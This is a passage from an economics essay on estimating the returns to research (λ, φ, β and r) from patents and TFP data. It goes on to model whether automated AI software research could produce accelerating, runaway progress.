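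A companion meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves (2020), *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, puts the average λ at around 0.2, which implies that parallel research efforts duplicate each other heavily. Here they did find some publication bias. Estimates of λ are higher when studies measure research by the number of people doing it or use instrumental variables, and lower when the sample includes only rich countries. The studies they cite cover whole countries, European regions and individual firms, so 0.2 is an average over very different settings.

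### Two measures and two exponents

The accounting estimate of −2 assumes that λ is one, while the patent studies estimate λ and φ together. We can separate the effect of λ from the effect of using patents by applying the accounting method to patents.

Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, give the necessary figures for the United States from 1968 to 2019. The number of patents in force grew by 2.41 per cent a year, and research spending divided by researchers' wages grew by 2.45 per cent. New applications as a proportion of patents in force, a rough measure of the growth rate of ideas, rose by 0.78 per cent a year. The equation for changes in growth then becomes

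0.78 = 2.45·λ − 2.41·β.

For each value of λ, this gives a φ that we can compare with the one from TFP:

| λ | φ from TFP, 1930s to early 2000s | φ from patents, 1968–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.1 |

With λ at one, switching from TFP to patents raises φ by 2.4. Lowering λ to 0.2 then raises it by another 0.8, to slightly above the average in the meta-analysis. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but it suggests that the conflict comes mainly from the measure of knowledge and the assumed amount of duplication. A researcher who accepts λ = 0.2 should compare 0.8 with zero, not with −2.

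### Are patents and productivity the same thing in different units?

The value of φ depends on the units of knowledge, so patents might simply be a different scale for the same progress. Suppose that N is the stock of ideas and that productivity is A = N^κ, where κ measures how strongly ideas raise productivity. If ideas follow dN/dt = δ·S^λ·N^φ, the growth rate of productivity is

g_A = κ·g_N = κ·δ·S^λ·N^(−(1−φ)) = κ·δ·S^λ·A^(−(1−φ)/κ).

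The β measured from productivity is therefore (1 − φ)/κ. If κ is small, this β can be large even when φ for ideas is near one.

But κ also determines how fast the stock of ideas must grow. With φ = 0.9 for ideas and β = 3.1 for productivity, κ is 0.1/3.1, or about 0.03. Productivity growth of 1.5 per cent a year would then require the stock of ideas to grow by more than 40 per cent a year. Even with φ = 0.8, it would have to grow by 23 per cent.

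Patents have grown far more slowly than that. Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, calculates that the American stock of patent applications grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1980 to 2014, while output per worker grew by 1.6 per cent. In Herzer's model, which includes capital, this output growth implies that A grew by at most 1.1 per cent a year, so κ is at most about 0.38. With κ at 0.38, φ = 0.9 converts to a β of 0.26 for productivity, and φ = 0.8 to 0.53. In productivity units, φ is then between about 0.5 and 0.75, still well above zero. A smaller κ would close more of the gap, but patents would then account for only part of productivity growth.

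A more basic objection to treating this as a change of units is that no constant exponent κ can convert the patent series into the TFP series. If A = N^κ, the growth rates of ideas and productivity must rise and fall together. But TFP growth fell by about 0.8 per cent of its value per year between the 1930s and the early 2000s, while patent applications rose relative to the existing stock after 1968.

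### When a patent stops meaning the same thing

The simplest explanation for the gap between patents and TFP is that firms now patent more of what they discover. American patent applications surged from the mid-1980s, and Growiec and colleagues accept that the gap may reflect a growing propensity to patent. The average patent may also have become less valuable, or more ideas may have yet to reach the market.

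Erdil and colleagues warn that legal changes can also affect patent numbers for reasons that have little to do with research. For example, if a court ruling makes software easier to patent, applications can rise even if software hasn't improved.

If the number of patents per idea has risen by only 1 per cent a year, for long enough to affect the stock as well as the flow, true ideas grew by 1.41 per cent a year instead of 2.41. With λ at one, the patent estimate of φ then falls from 0.3 to −0.2, which removes about a fifth of the difference between the patent and TFP estimates. Nobody knows the size of the trend, though Growiec and colleagues report that their findings largely hold when they count only breakthrough patents or use TFP adjusted for changes in quality.

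The way economists construct the patent stock creates another problem. They typically add each year's patents to the existing stock and subtract about 15 per cent of the old stock each year. If patenting grows steadily by 3 per cent a year, the stock is always about 5.7 times the annual flow. A country that files ten times as many patents as another therefore has ten times the stock, whatever the reason for the difference. A regression of new patents on the stock would give an exponent of exactly one, even if past discoveries did not help researchers.

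Careful studies control for research effort and remove permanent differences between countries by allowing each country its own average level. These controls do not remove slow changes in patenting habits. If a country's firms start to patent twice as many of their inventions, the stock moves about 80 per cent of the way to its new level within ten years, so a high stock and a high flow again appear together. This could help explain why Neves and Sequeira find lower values of φ when studies measure knowledge by something other than the patent stock.

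### A country's own ideas and the world's

A country can also have a high φ even if φ for the world is much lower. *Measuring the "Ideas" Production Function* (Porter and Stern, 2000) compared how many patents the American patent office granted to inventors from different OECD countries. It found that the productivity of a country's researchers rises in proportion to the country's own stock of ideas, as Romer assumed, but that the rest of the world's stock has no effect or a negative one. Discoveries abroad can help researchers, but they also raise the standard an invention has to meet to count as new.

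World growth depends on the sum of the two effects. For illustration, suppose the exponent on a country's own stock is 1 and the exponent on the world's stock is −0.5. If one small country doubles its stock, its researchers become twice as productive. If every country doubles its stock, they become only 1.41 times as productive, so φ for the world is 0.5. If the world exponent were zero, φ would be 1.

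Many studies compare countries after removing whatever is common to all of them in a given year. If easy discoveries are running out worldwide, this removes much of the evidence for it. The estimate then depends on whether countries with more ideas than usual, relative to the others, also produce more new ones. The meta-analyses fit this explanation, since φ is higher in studies that account for foreign research, and in the 2017 version also in those that remove effects common to each year. Putting an estimate from such a study straight into a model of the world economy would be a mistake, because it reflects competition between countries.

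Porter and Stern also found that the link between a country's production of ideas and its overall productivity growth is small, which means that κ is small in the notation above. They concluded that the conditions for Romer's kind of growth may hold in individual economies, but that the resulting growth may be modest.

### Harder to find, or harder to use?

Productivity growth per researcher is the number of ideas per researcher times the growth that each idea produces. A fall in research productivity could come from either part. In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025, reissued 2026), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues attribute it to a fall in the growth that each idea produces.

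Taken at face value, the American patent figures support the same conclusion. Applications per researcher rose by 1.1 per cent a year between 1968 and 2019, and total applications rose about fivefold. TFP growth did not rise, so TFP growth per application fell by at least four fifths.

For a forecast of income, it does not matter which part fell, because β measured on TFP covers both, but it matters more for whether the decline can be reversed. A change in policy might restore some of the lost growth if firms are slow to adopt good ideas or if patents protect established firms from competition, but not if each discovery improves a smaller part of a larger economy. Value per patent would also fall if firms had started to patent trivial inventions, in which case valuable ideas may have become harder to find after all.

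Growiec and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that researchers lack equipment. Most growth models treat research as labour alone or as a flow of spending. They measure the accumulated stock of research capital, which includes laboratories, computers and instruments such as telescopes. This stock grew by 3.4 per cent a year, while the number of researchers grew by 2.1 per cent. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.7 to 0.8. Because this is below one, extra researchers cannot easily make up for missing equipment, and the scarcer input limits research output.

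After allowing for capital, they find that the remaining productivity of research has fluctuated around a constant level. They conclude that ideas have not become harder to find but require better equipment. Because they measure output as the absolute number of patent applications, constant productivity means that the same inputs produce the same number of new ideas even though patents in force more than tripled. This implies φ = 0 rather than φ = 1. They also find that researchers' own productivity rose by about 1 per cent a year, which would make φ somewhat positive if accumulated knowledge caused the rise.

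Their figures also show that proportional growth became more difficult, since applications per researcher fell by 1.3 per cent a year relative to patents in force. If each new discovery needs more equipment than the last, the cost of discovery is still rising, whether or not we describe ideas as harder to find.

### Tests between the two schools

Economists have also used regressions to choose between semi-endogenous and second-generation models. In a second-generation model, growth depends on research per product line, S/M, so research per line cannot trend upward if TFP growth does not, and TFP growth has had no upward trend. Economists cannot count product lines directly, so they usually use employment or GDP as a proxy and test whether the research share of the economy is stable. In a semi-endogenous model, the research share can rise for a long time, but TFP and research input must move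 together in the long run, with A proportional to S^r when growth is constant.

Ha and Howitt (2007) made both checks on American data from 1950 to 2000. They found that the research share fluctuated around a stable level and that TFP and research had no stable long-run relationship. Both results favour second-generation models. Madsen (2007) reached the same conclusion with a century of data from OECD countries. Madsen (2008) found strong evidence that research moves together with the size of the economy and only weak evidence that it moves together with TFP. Madsen and others later drew similar conclusions from data on India, six Asian economies and nearly four centuries of British history.

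Herzer reviewed 17 such tests, with these results:

| Conclusion | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Favours second-generation models | 9 |
| Favours a hybrid, with φ below one and the number of products growing more slowly than population | 3 |
| Fits none of these models | 3 |
| Counts against semi-endogenous models without supporting the alternative | 1 |
| Favours semi-endogenous models | 1 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. *Semi-endogenous versus fully endogenous growth theory* (Barcenilla-Visús, López-Pueyo and Sanaú-Villarroya, 2014) studied ten manufacturing industries in six countries and claimed strong support for semi-endogenous growth. Herzer classifies it as fitting no model because some of its coefficients have the wrong sign. The level of analysis may also matter. *Accounting for Productivity Growth* found that comparisons between countries favoured second-generation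 models, while evidence from OECD manufacturing sectors favoured semi-endogenous ones.

The nine-to-one count is weak evidence because many of the nine rely on a questionable step. The recorded share of American workers in research tripled between 1950 and 1993, so it was not stable. Herzer applied a standard test to this series. The test classified the share as stable when it included one past year's change, as the usual selection rules recommend, but not when it included four. Because the test can classify a share that tripled as stable, its results are poor evidence for a theory that depends on stability.

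Gaps in the data can bias the tests against semi-endogenous models. For India, researcher numbers between 1950 and 1990 exist only at ten-year intervals, and the years between were filled in. If the filled-in values differ much from the true ones, they can hide a real relationship between research and TFP. The American series that Ha and Howitt used also has many gaps. Several studies count a positive effect of the research share on growth in favour of second-generation models, but this effect does not rule out semi-endogenous models, in which a higher research share also raises growth temporarily.

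Herzer then ran new tests on the United States and 19 other OECD countries, using TFP and the number of researchers from 1981 to 2014. The results reversed the earlier conclusion. The research share rose in every country, and TFP moved together with the number of researchers. The estimate of r is 0.37 for the United States and 0.17 for the other countries. But when Herzer replaced the number of researchers with research spending adjusted for general inflation, the tests supported neither theory.

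### Why some productivity studies also find a high φ

Herzer uses TFP instead of patents and estimates φ at 0.66 for the United States and 0.93 for the other countries. These estimates probably reflect a problem of scale and do not independently support the patent studies.

In the idea production function, a 1 per cent rise in A lowers the growth rate by β per cent of its value, or 0.01·β percentage points if growth is 1 per cent a year. Herzer regresses the growth rate itself, not its logarithm, on the logarithms of A and S. The coefficients are therefore approximately β and λ multiplied by the growth rate, but Herzer treats them as β and λ. If β is 3 and growth is 1 per cent, Herzer's method would give 0.03 for β and therefore φ = 0.97.

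Dividing by the growth rate gives a β of about 7 and a λ of 1.2 for the 19 countries. For the United States it gives a β of 34 and a λ of 13, which are implausibly high. The U.S. coefficient more likely measures how quickly TFP recovers after a recession than how quickly ideas become harder to find. The ratio r does not have this problem, because the growth rate multiplies both coefficients and cancels.

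Other growth regressions need the same correction. Madsen's 2008 estimates of λ are typically below 0.04, which seems to imply almost complete duplication. At a growth rate of 2 per cent, however, a coefficient of 0.02 would correspond to λ = 1. Any average that includes such coefficients without converting them understates λ, and it overstates φ if the coefficients on A are also left unconverted.

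### How much can one country's history show?

Even with the right equation, American data can barely separate λ from β. Erdil and colleagues compare several methods of estimating them. The simplest divides the growth of A by the growth of research input, which estimates only r, not λ and β separately. This method works best near a balanced growth path, and it also works well away from one if research input keeps rising and λ is large enough. For one chess program, however, it overstated r almost threefold.

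A linear regression can estimate both exponents by relating the logarithm of the growth rate to the logarithms of A and S. But a negative growth rate has no logarithm, and American TFP fell between 1976 and 1983. Erdil and colleagues therefore add random shocks to the idea production function and use maximum likelihood to look for the exponents that make the observed history most probable. When data are too scarce for this, they recommend Bayesian estimation, which starts with a wide range of plausible values and narrows it as evidence comes in. Even one observation of progress over a decade or two can narrow the range considerably, although it cannot show whether the equation is right.

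Maximum likelihood estimation on Bloom and colleagues' series for 1948 to 2014 gives a β of 5.4 and a λ of 1.3. The estimates are very imprecise, with standard errors of about 2.5 and 0.8, because TFP and research both rose fairly smoothly. Their logarithms have a correlation of 0.974, which makes their effects hard to separate. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ multiplies the useful sample size by 1 − ρ², which here reduces 66 annual observations to about three.

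The data do not even establish that the number of researchers affects growth. Erdil and colleagues compared their model with one in which λ is zero, so that researchers have no effect. The model with researchers fitted better, but chance alone would produce an improvement that large about 13 per cent of the time. They report that in other fields too, often no available measure of research input significantly improves the fit, so economists cannot simply try several measures and keep the one that fits best.

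This result is only weak evidence that research has no effect on technology, because a test with about three useful observations would probably miss even a large effect, and it would be strange if there were none. But it does mean that the American time series can't justify confidence in λ = 1. More sophisticated statistics would not solve the problem of cause and effect, since research budgets may grow because a field looks promising. A convincing study would need something that changed research effort without otherwise affecting progress, and Erdil and colleagues could not find a suitable candidate.

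The estimates agree much better on r. These all use TFP, with φ as originally reported:

| Estimate | φ | r |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, λ = 1 | −2.1 | 0.32 |
| Erdil and colleagues, λ above zero | −4.4 | 0.25 |
| Herzer, United States | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Herzer, 19 other countries | 0.93 | 0.17 |

The patent studies may imply a value close to this range. An average φ of 0.8 and an average λ of 0.2 imply an r of 1 for patents. Multiplying by a κ of at most 0.38 gives at most 0.38 for productivity. This result is sensitive to φ and would double if φ were 0.9, but it suggests that the two literatures' estimates differ less in their implications for long-run growth than in φ.

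Agreement on r is enough to predict the effect of steady growth in research, but the effect of a sudden increase also depends on λ. If research input rose tenfold overnight, growth would at first rise tenfold with λ at one, but only 1.6-fold with λ at 0.2.

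## What happens when machines do the research?

A tenfold jump in research input is hard to imagine while people do the research, because researchers take decades to raise and train, whereas software can be copied in minutes. At the AI company Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026, according to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

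They also estimate how many researchers AI could replace. OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. The hardware could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the calculation assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's.

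What this would do to growth depends on which part of the idea production function, dA/dt = δ·S^λ·A^φ, the machines change.

### Better tools, more researchers or better use of knowledge

A tool that makes every researcher more productive raises δ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper photocopier, which was introduced in 1959 and saved researchers trips to the library. It presumably also helped Xerox's engineers design the next photocopier, but that feedback faded almost immediately. When δ rises, growth jumps and then drifts back to λ·n/β, as it does after a rise in the research share. Doubling δ eventually makes A 2^(1/β) times as large as it would otherwise have been, or 1.25 times with β = 3.1.

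The tools would have to keep improving to raise growth permanently. If δ rises by d per cent a year, long-run growth is (λ·n + d)/β. With a constant population and β at 3.1, growth of 2 per cent a year would require the tools to raise researchers' productivity by 6.2 per cent every year.

AI can also multiply S. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024) present a model in which some researchers work on AI algorithms and others on general knowledge, and progress in each field multiplies the effective number of researchers in the other. With λ at 0.8 in both fields, β at 3.1 for general knowledge and 0.4 for algorithms, and population growth of 1 per cent, general knowledge grows by 1.6 per cent a year and algorithms by 5.2 per cent. Without help from AI, general knowledge would grow by only 0.26 per cent.

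AI raises growth about sixfold here, but growth remains proportional to population growth. For a population that shrinks by 1 per cent a year, Almeida and colleagues report growth of −1.6 per cent. Their equations cannot produce negative growth, because research in them never destroys knowledge. Growth fades to zero instead.

Almeida and colleagues conclude that a growth explosion is not imminent, but this depends heavily on the β for algorithms. In the long run, 1 per cent more algorithms yields 0.8/3.1, or 0.26 per cent, more general knowledge, and 1 per cent more general knowledge yields 0.8/0.4, or 2 per cent, more algorithms. A 1 per cent increase in algorithms therefore leads to a further increase of 0.52 per cent, and the feedback dies out. Almeida and colleagues base their 0.4 on chip research, for which Bloom and colleagues found a β of 0.2. With a β of 0.2, the further increase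 is 1.03 per cent, and growth accelerates without limit.

Jones instead treats automation as the share of research tasks that machines do. Almeida and colleagues report that long-run growth is n/(β − a) if a is that share, λ is 1 and the number of machines grows with output. With β = 3.1 and population growth (n) of 1 per cent, automating nearly every task would raise growth only from 0.32 to 0.48 per cent. With β = 0.66, growth would become infinite once machines did two thirds of the tasks.

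Finally, AI may help researchers find and combine what people already know, which would raise φ. A permanent rise in φ does raise long-run growth. For example, if φ rose from −2.1 to −1.1, r would rise from 0.32 to 0.48, making growth about 50% faster for any given population growth rate.

In another model by Almeida and colleagues, φ rises with the stock of AI knowledge relative to general knowledge. This effect limits itself, because a higher φ speeds up the growth of general knowledge, which brings the ratio back down. With their values for the AI field (λ = 0.1 and β = 0.14), the equations imply that φ settles at 0.86. Both stocks then grow at the same rate, 0.7 per cent a year if population grows by 1 per cent.

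They also consider AI that raises λ by weeding out dead ends. If λ and the number of researchers both keep rising, growth accelerates for ever. But it's hard to see why λ would keep rising past one, since at that point there is no duplication left.

### Will AI be used to combine distant ideas?

φ would rise only if researchers actually used AI to draw on more of the existing stock. When the first images from the Hubble Space Telescope came back blurred, scientists sharpened them with existing algorithms, which doctors later adopted for early screening. Combinations of such distant fields are hard to find but can be very valuable.

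In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) model firms that choose how distant the ideas they combine are. AI makes distant combinations easier to find. It also helps competitors, so each innovation earns profits for a shorter time before another replaces it, which makes large but risky advances less attractive. Under some conditions, firms become more ambitious as AI takes over research tasks, but return to incremental work once AI's share of those tasks passes a certain level. Knowledge may still grow faster because innovations arrive more often, but in the paper's simulations growth can slow if firms return to incremental work quickly enough.

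The evidence they cite is mixed. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6 per cent. The difference in output may partly reflect which scientists take up AI. Hill and Stein studied AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, and found that basic research on proteins whose structure had been unavailable increased relative to research on other proteins. None of these findings measures φ, and a narrower range of topics could also mean more duplication, which would lower λ.

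### When research input grows with knowledge

In most of these models, the number of people still limits research. Now suppose that machines do all of it, on a fixed stock of hardware, and that what they research is AI itself. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work of a fixed quality one unit of computing yields. If A doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many automated researchers, so research input is S = k·A, where the constant k depends on the hardware. Putting this into the idea production function gives

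dA/dt = δ·(k·A)^λ·A^φ = δ·k^λ·A^(λ+φ).

Dividing by A, with φ = 1 − β, gives the growth rate

g = δ·k^λ·A^(λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than one, growth rises as A rises. If r equals one, growth is constant, and if r is below one, growth falls as A rises.

φ does not have to reach one for growth to accelerate. The condition is λ + φ > 1, so with λ at 0.6, any φ above 0.4 is enough. Holding the number of researchers fixed, each improvement still makes the next percentage gain harder. But each improvement also adds researchers, and with r above one the added researchers more than make up for the added difficulty.

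Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition that does not assume research input rises in proportion to efficiency. They multiply r by two other elasticities: the percentage rise in research effort when AI capability rises by 1 per cent, and the percentage rise in capability when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds one. If r is 2 but the other two are each 0.6, the product is 0.72 and progress slows.

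Cunningham and colleagues point out that machines able to design better machines may not set off an "intelligence explosion", because diminishing returns can outweigh the feedback even when machines do all the research. The statistician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that such an explosion would unquestionably follow.

### How long until the singularity?

In this model, if r is above one, A becomes infinite at a definite date, which economists call a singularity. To find the date, note that g is proportional to A^(λ−β), so g itself grows at the rate (λ − β)·g. This means that

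dg/dt = (λ − β)·g².

The inverse, 1/g, is easier to follow. Its rate of change is −(dg/dt)/g², which is simply −(λ − β), so it falls by the same amount every year:

1/g = 1/g_0 − (λ − β)·t.

Growth becomes infinite when 1/g reaches zero, which happens after

t* = 1/((λ − β)·g_0).

Because g/g_0 equals (A/A_0)^(λ−β), the path of g also gives the path of A. The table shows three cases, all with initial growth of 1, or 100 per cent a year. At that constant rate, compounded continuously, A would grow 2.7-fold each year.

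| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.3 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| r | 2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Growth rate after 3 years | 1,000% | 143% | 36% |
| A after 3 years | about 2,150 times | 35 times | 5.6 times |
| Singularity | after 3.3 years | after 10 years | never |
| A after 10 years | – | – | 26 times |

In the last column, growth does not explode, and it has fallen to 14 per cent a year by the end of the decade. A still rises about 26-fold over that decade because growth is so fast at the start, but it would rise only 2.8-fold over the next ten years. An r below one therefore rules out runaway growth but still allows a decade of very fast progress.

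Whether growth accelerates depends on r, but how fast it does so depends on λ − β. If λ were 0.06 and β were 0.03, r would still be 2, but the singularity would be 33 years away instead of 3.3.

The equation for 1/g also implies that growth reaches ten times its initial rate when nine tenths of the time to the singularity has passed. Chan and colleagues work out a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates from three fields of AI research. They start with software efficiency doubling in 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. By then A has risen about 370-fold, and the model's singularity is two months away.

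### What an infinite value means

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite in reality. A singularity marks a date before which the model must stop fitting. It can still describe a large part of the rise well, just as exponential growth describes the early spread of a disease that eventually runs out of people to infect. (Ord uses r for the exponent λ + φ, so the first case in the table has an r of 1.3 in that paper and 2 here. The threshold is one either way.)

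The differential equation also assumes that every improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, developers have to design, train and deploy a new system first. Ord calls the time for one round of this feedback the generation time, and proves that A can become infinite in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. With a fixed generation time, there are only finitely many rounds before any date, and each adds a finite amount.

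A model that Ord takes from Ray Solomonoff shows how shrinking generation times produce a singularity. Suppose AI researchers run on the chips they design, and their first doubling of chip speed takes two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings take four years in total. If no doubling can take less than a month, chip speed eventually doubles once a month and never becomes infinite.

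The delay matters less before that point. In the first case in the table, if the developer can upgrade its automated researchers only every three months, A is about 185 times its starting level after three years instead of 2,150 times. It passes 1,900 times half a year later and reaches about 180,000 times after four years. There is no singularity, but for most practical purposes the developer is only a few months behind.

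Ord thinks generation times will likely hit a floor. In that case, growth would accelerate while machines replaced people in the research process, then continue at a fast but constant rate, and finally level off as the software approached some limit.

### Counting in effective researchers

The value of r depends on the units of A, so "r exceeds one" has no meaning until those units are fixed. The derivation above fixed them by assuming that S is proportional to A. A must therefore be measured in effective researchers, meaning the number of human researchers needed to do the same work.

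To allow for other measures, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lets research input from a given stock of hardware rise as A^η. The condition for acceleration becomes

λ·η/β > 1.

If an economist switches from A to A², λ/β doubles, but η halves, and the product stays the same.

The answer can easily depend on the units used to measure A. Existing estimates of r for AI research mostly use training efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing to train a model to a given standard. Suppose developers match an existing model's performance with half as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The new model takes half as much computing to run. By a common rule of thumb that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses, it also needs half as much training data, so training it takes a quarter as much computing. Training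 efficiency has risen fourfold, but the number of copies the hardware can run has only doubled, so η is 0.5. An r of 1.5 in units of training efficiency would then be 0.75 in units of effective researchers, and growth would fade.

Developers can also use better training to make models more capable instead of cheaper, but it is much less clear how many extra researchers that is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. It could be too cautious, since many mediocre researchers may not add up to one brilliant one. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player, beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move with advice from four world-class players. It is not obvious that adding any number of voters of the same quality would have changed the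 result.

Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, which in that model is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Greater efficiency alone eventually stops helping, because the tasks that only people can do limit progress. Greater capability alone spreads the same hardware over more tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, but it can happen without research ever being fully automated if the share of tasks left to people shrinks quickly. The condition for efficiency is still λ·η/β > 1.

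### A surge without a runaway loop

Very fast progress does not require r above one if the number of AI researchers grows for other reasons, such as companies buying more computers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers how this would affect technology in general, and estimates that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year on current trends, with a tenfold gain from cheaper operation and a 2.5-fold gain from more hardware. Its conservative scenario begins when AI does as much research as all human researchers together. The scenario assumes no software feedback loop, and AI research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade, or about 10 million-fold in total.

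With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, the paper reports that A rises about 50-fold, which equals more than 300 years of progress at a normal rate of 1.25 per cent a year. This seems slightly too high. If research input grows at a constant rate g_S, the formula for A^β gives

A = A_0·[1 + β·g_0·(e^(λ·g_S·t) − 1)/(λ·g_S)]^(1/β).

Fivefold growth a year corresponds to g_S = 1.61. After ten years, A is about 33 times its starting level, which equals about 280 years of normal progress. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, which imply nearly the same r, A is about 55 times its starting level, which equals about 310 years of normal progress.

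The paper also calculates the research effort needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. Raising growth tenfold immediately requires effort to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Effort then has to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of the usual 4 per cent, because ideas become harder to find ten times as fast. After ten years, it is about 620 times its original level, far less than in the conservative scenario.

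Without a feedback loop, progress depends on continued growth in the workforce. At the end of the conservative scenario, A is growing by about 50 per cent a year. If AI research effort then stopped growing, that rate would halve within ten months and fall below 4 per cent after another decade, even though effort would still be 10 million times its original level.

These figures apply exponents from an economy that grew by one or two per cent a year to one that grows many times faster. They also assume that thinking can substitute for laboratories, clinical trials and other physical work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that the need for physical work would slow progress in some fields, but expects enough progress in others, such as mathematics and computational biology, to make a century of progress in a decade likely. This is less plausible for TFP than for science, since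 a theorem or a simulation raises output only when someone puts it to use.

### When people were the feedback loop

Humanity may already have lived through a version of the runaway loop. Ord recounts Kremer's finding that over the last million years the growth rate of population was roughly proportional to its size. Kremer's explanation was that better technology fed more people, who in turn invented more technology. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reports that growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent. A simple curve fitted to the data from 10,000 BCE onwards reaches infinity by 2047.

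The loop broke around 1880, when people in the richest countries began responding to higher incomes by having fewer children, so additional output no longer produced additional researchers. In those countries, income per person has grown at a roughly constant rate since about 1900. The timing fits the theory well, although estimates of output in the distant past are very rough.

Davidson argues that AI could restore the feedback loop between ideas and output. If AI systems can replace people in both research and production, more ideas lead to more output, which pays for more AI systems, which find more ideas. Because the old loop produced accelerating growth, Davidson expects by default that the new one would too.

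The same equation shows how far the comparison applies to software. Suppose land is fixed and population grows until income per person returns to subsistence. If land's share of income is one third, output per person is proportional to A/L^(1/3), so population rises in proportion to A³, and doubling A eventually supports eight times as many people. In the notation above, η is 3, and growth accelerates whenever r is above one third. Growth would therefore have accelerated historically even if ideas had been quite hard to find, with φ well below zero.

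On fixed hardware, doubling software efficiency supports only twice as many automated researchers, so η is 1 and a software loop fizzles out unless r exceeds one. The long acceleration before 1880 is consistent with values of r below that threshold. It is better evidence for a loop in which rising output also pays for more hardware, because the number of AI researchers can then grow faster than software efficiency alone would allow.

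## Are the returns to AI software research high enough for runaway progress?

On fixed hardware, automated researchers can sustain accelerating progress only if r for AI software is above one. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which describes how Google DeepMind plans for advanced AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) treat a runaway feedback loop as plausible because of research on growth models. That research's conclusions depend heavily on r, and published estimates of r for software mostly fall between 0.8 and 4.

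### Efficiency at a fixed task

To estimate r for a kind of software, researchers usually divide the growth rate of its efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. They measure efficiency at a fixed task, such as recognising objects in photographs with a given accuracy. This excludes the performance gains that come from using bigger computers, which would stop if hardware stopped growing.

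All growth rates below are continuous, so 0.69 a year means doubling every year. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, the computing needed to reach a fixed score halves about every nine months, according to a study that Tadepalli cites. Efficiency therefore grows at 0.92 a year. If research effort doubled every year, r would be 0.92/0.69, or 1.3. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4 to 25 months, which would put r anywhere between 0.5 and 3.

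The data on chess software are much better. Volunteers have updated the open-source program Stockfish frequently since 2013, so Erdil and colleagues could trace how much less computing each version needs to play equally well. The series has a large jump in 2020, when Stockfish began to use neural networks. They estimate r at 0.83 using a fuller statistical model, because the simple ratio of growth rates overstated r almost threefold here. An error of that size could produce an estimate above the threshold even if the true r were 0.4.

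Other fields have no such series. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, had only one average rate of software progress each for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research input by the number of published papers and estimated r with Bayesian methods.

Two further estimates rely more on judgement. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) reports that Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated r at 1.2, after raising it to account for new abilities and lowering it for limited computing. The model behind that figure, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), describes a software loop on fixed hardware. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software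 Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a range for r of 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 after allowing for limited computing.

| Estimate | Domain | Data | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | chess | versions of Stockfish, 2013–2024 | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | average efficiency growth, number of papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | average efficiency growth, number of papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
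| Davidson and Houlden | AI software | computer vision, then adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | doubling times in several domains, input growth | – | 1–4 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, because the chess range is a 95 per cent interval, Ho and Whitfill's are 90 per cent intervals, and the last two rest partly on judgement. Ho and Whitfill's interval for reinforcement learning, from 0.38 to 2.71, is even wider than their interval for vision.

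Davidson and Houlden's figure and Ho and Whitfill's figure for vision both draw on progress in image recognition, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Returns also differ between types of software. Davidson and colleagues list estimates of 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources) and 3.5 for problem solvers. A developer's automated researchers would work on something closer to language models than to any of these types of software, and the data for language models are among the weakest.

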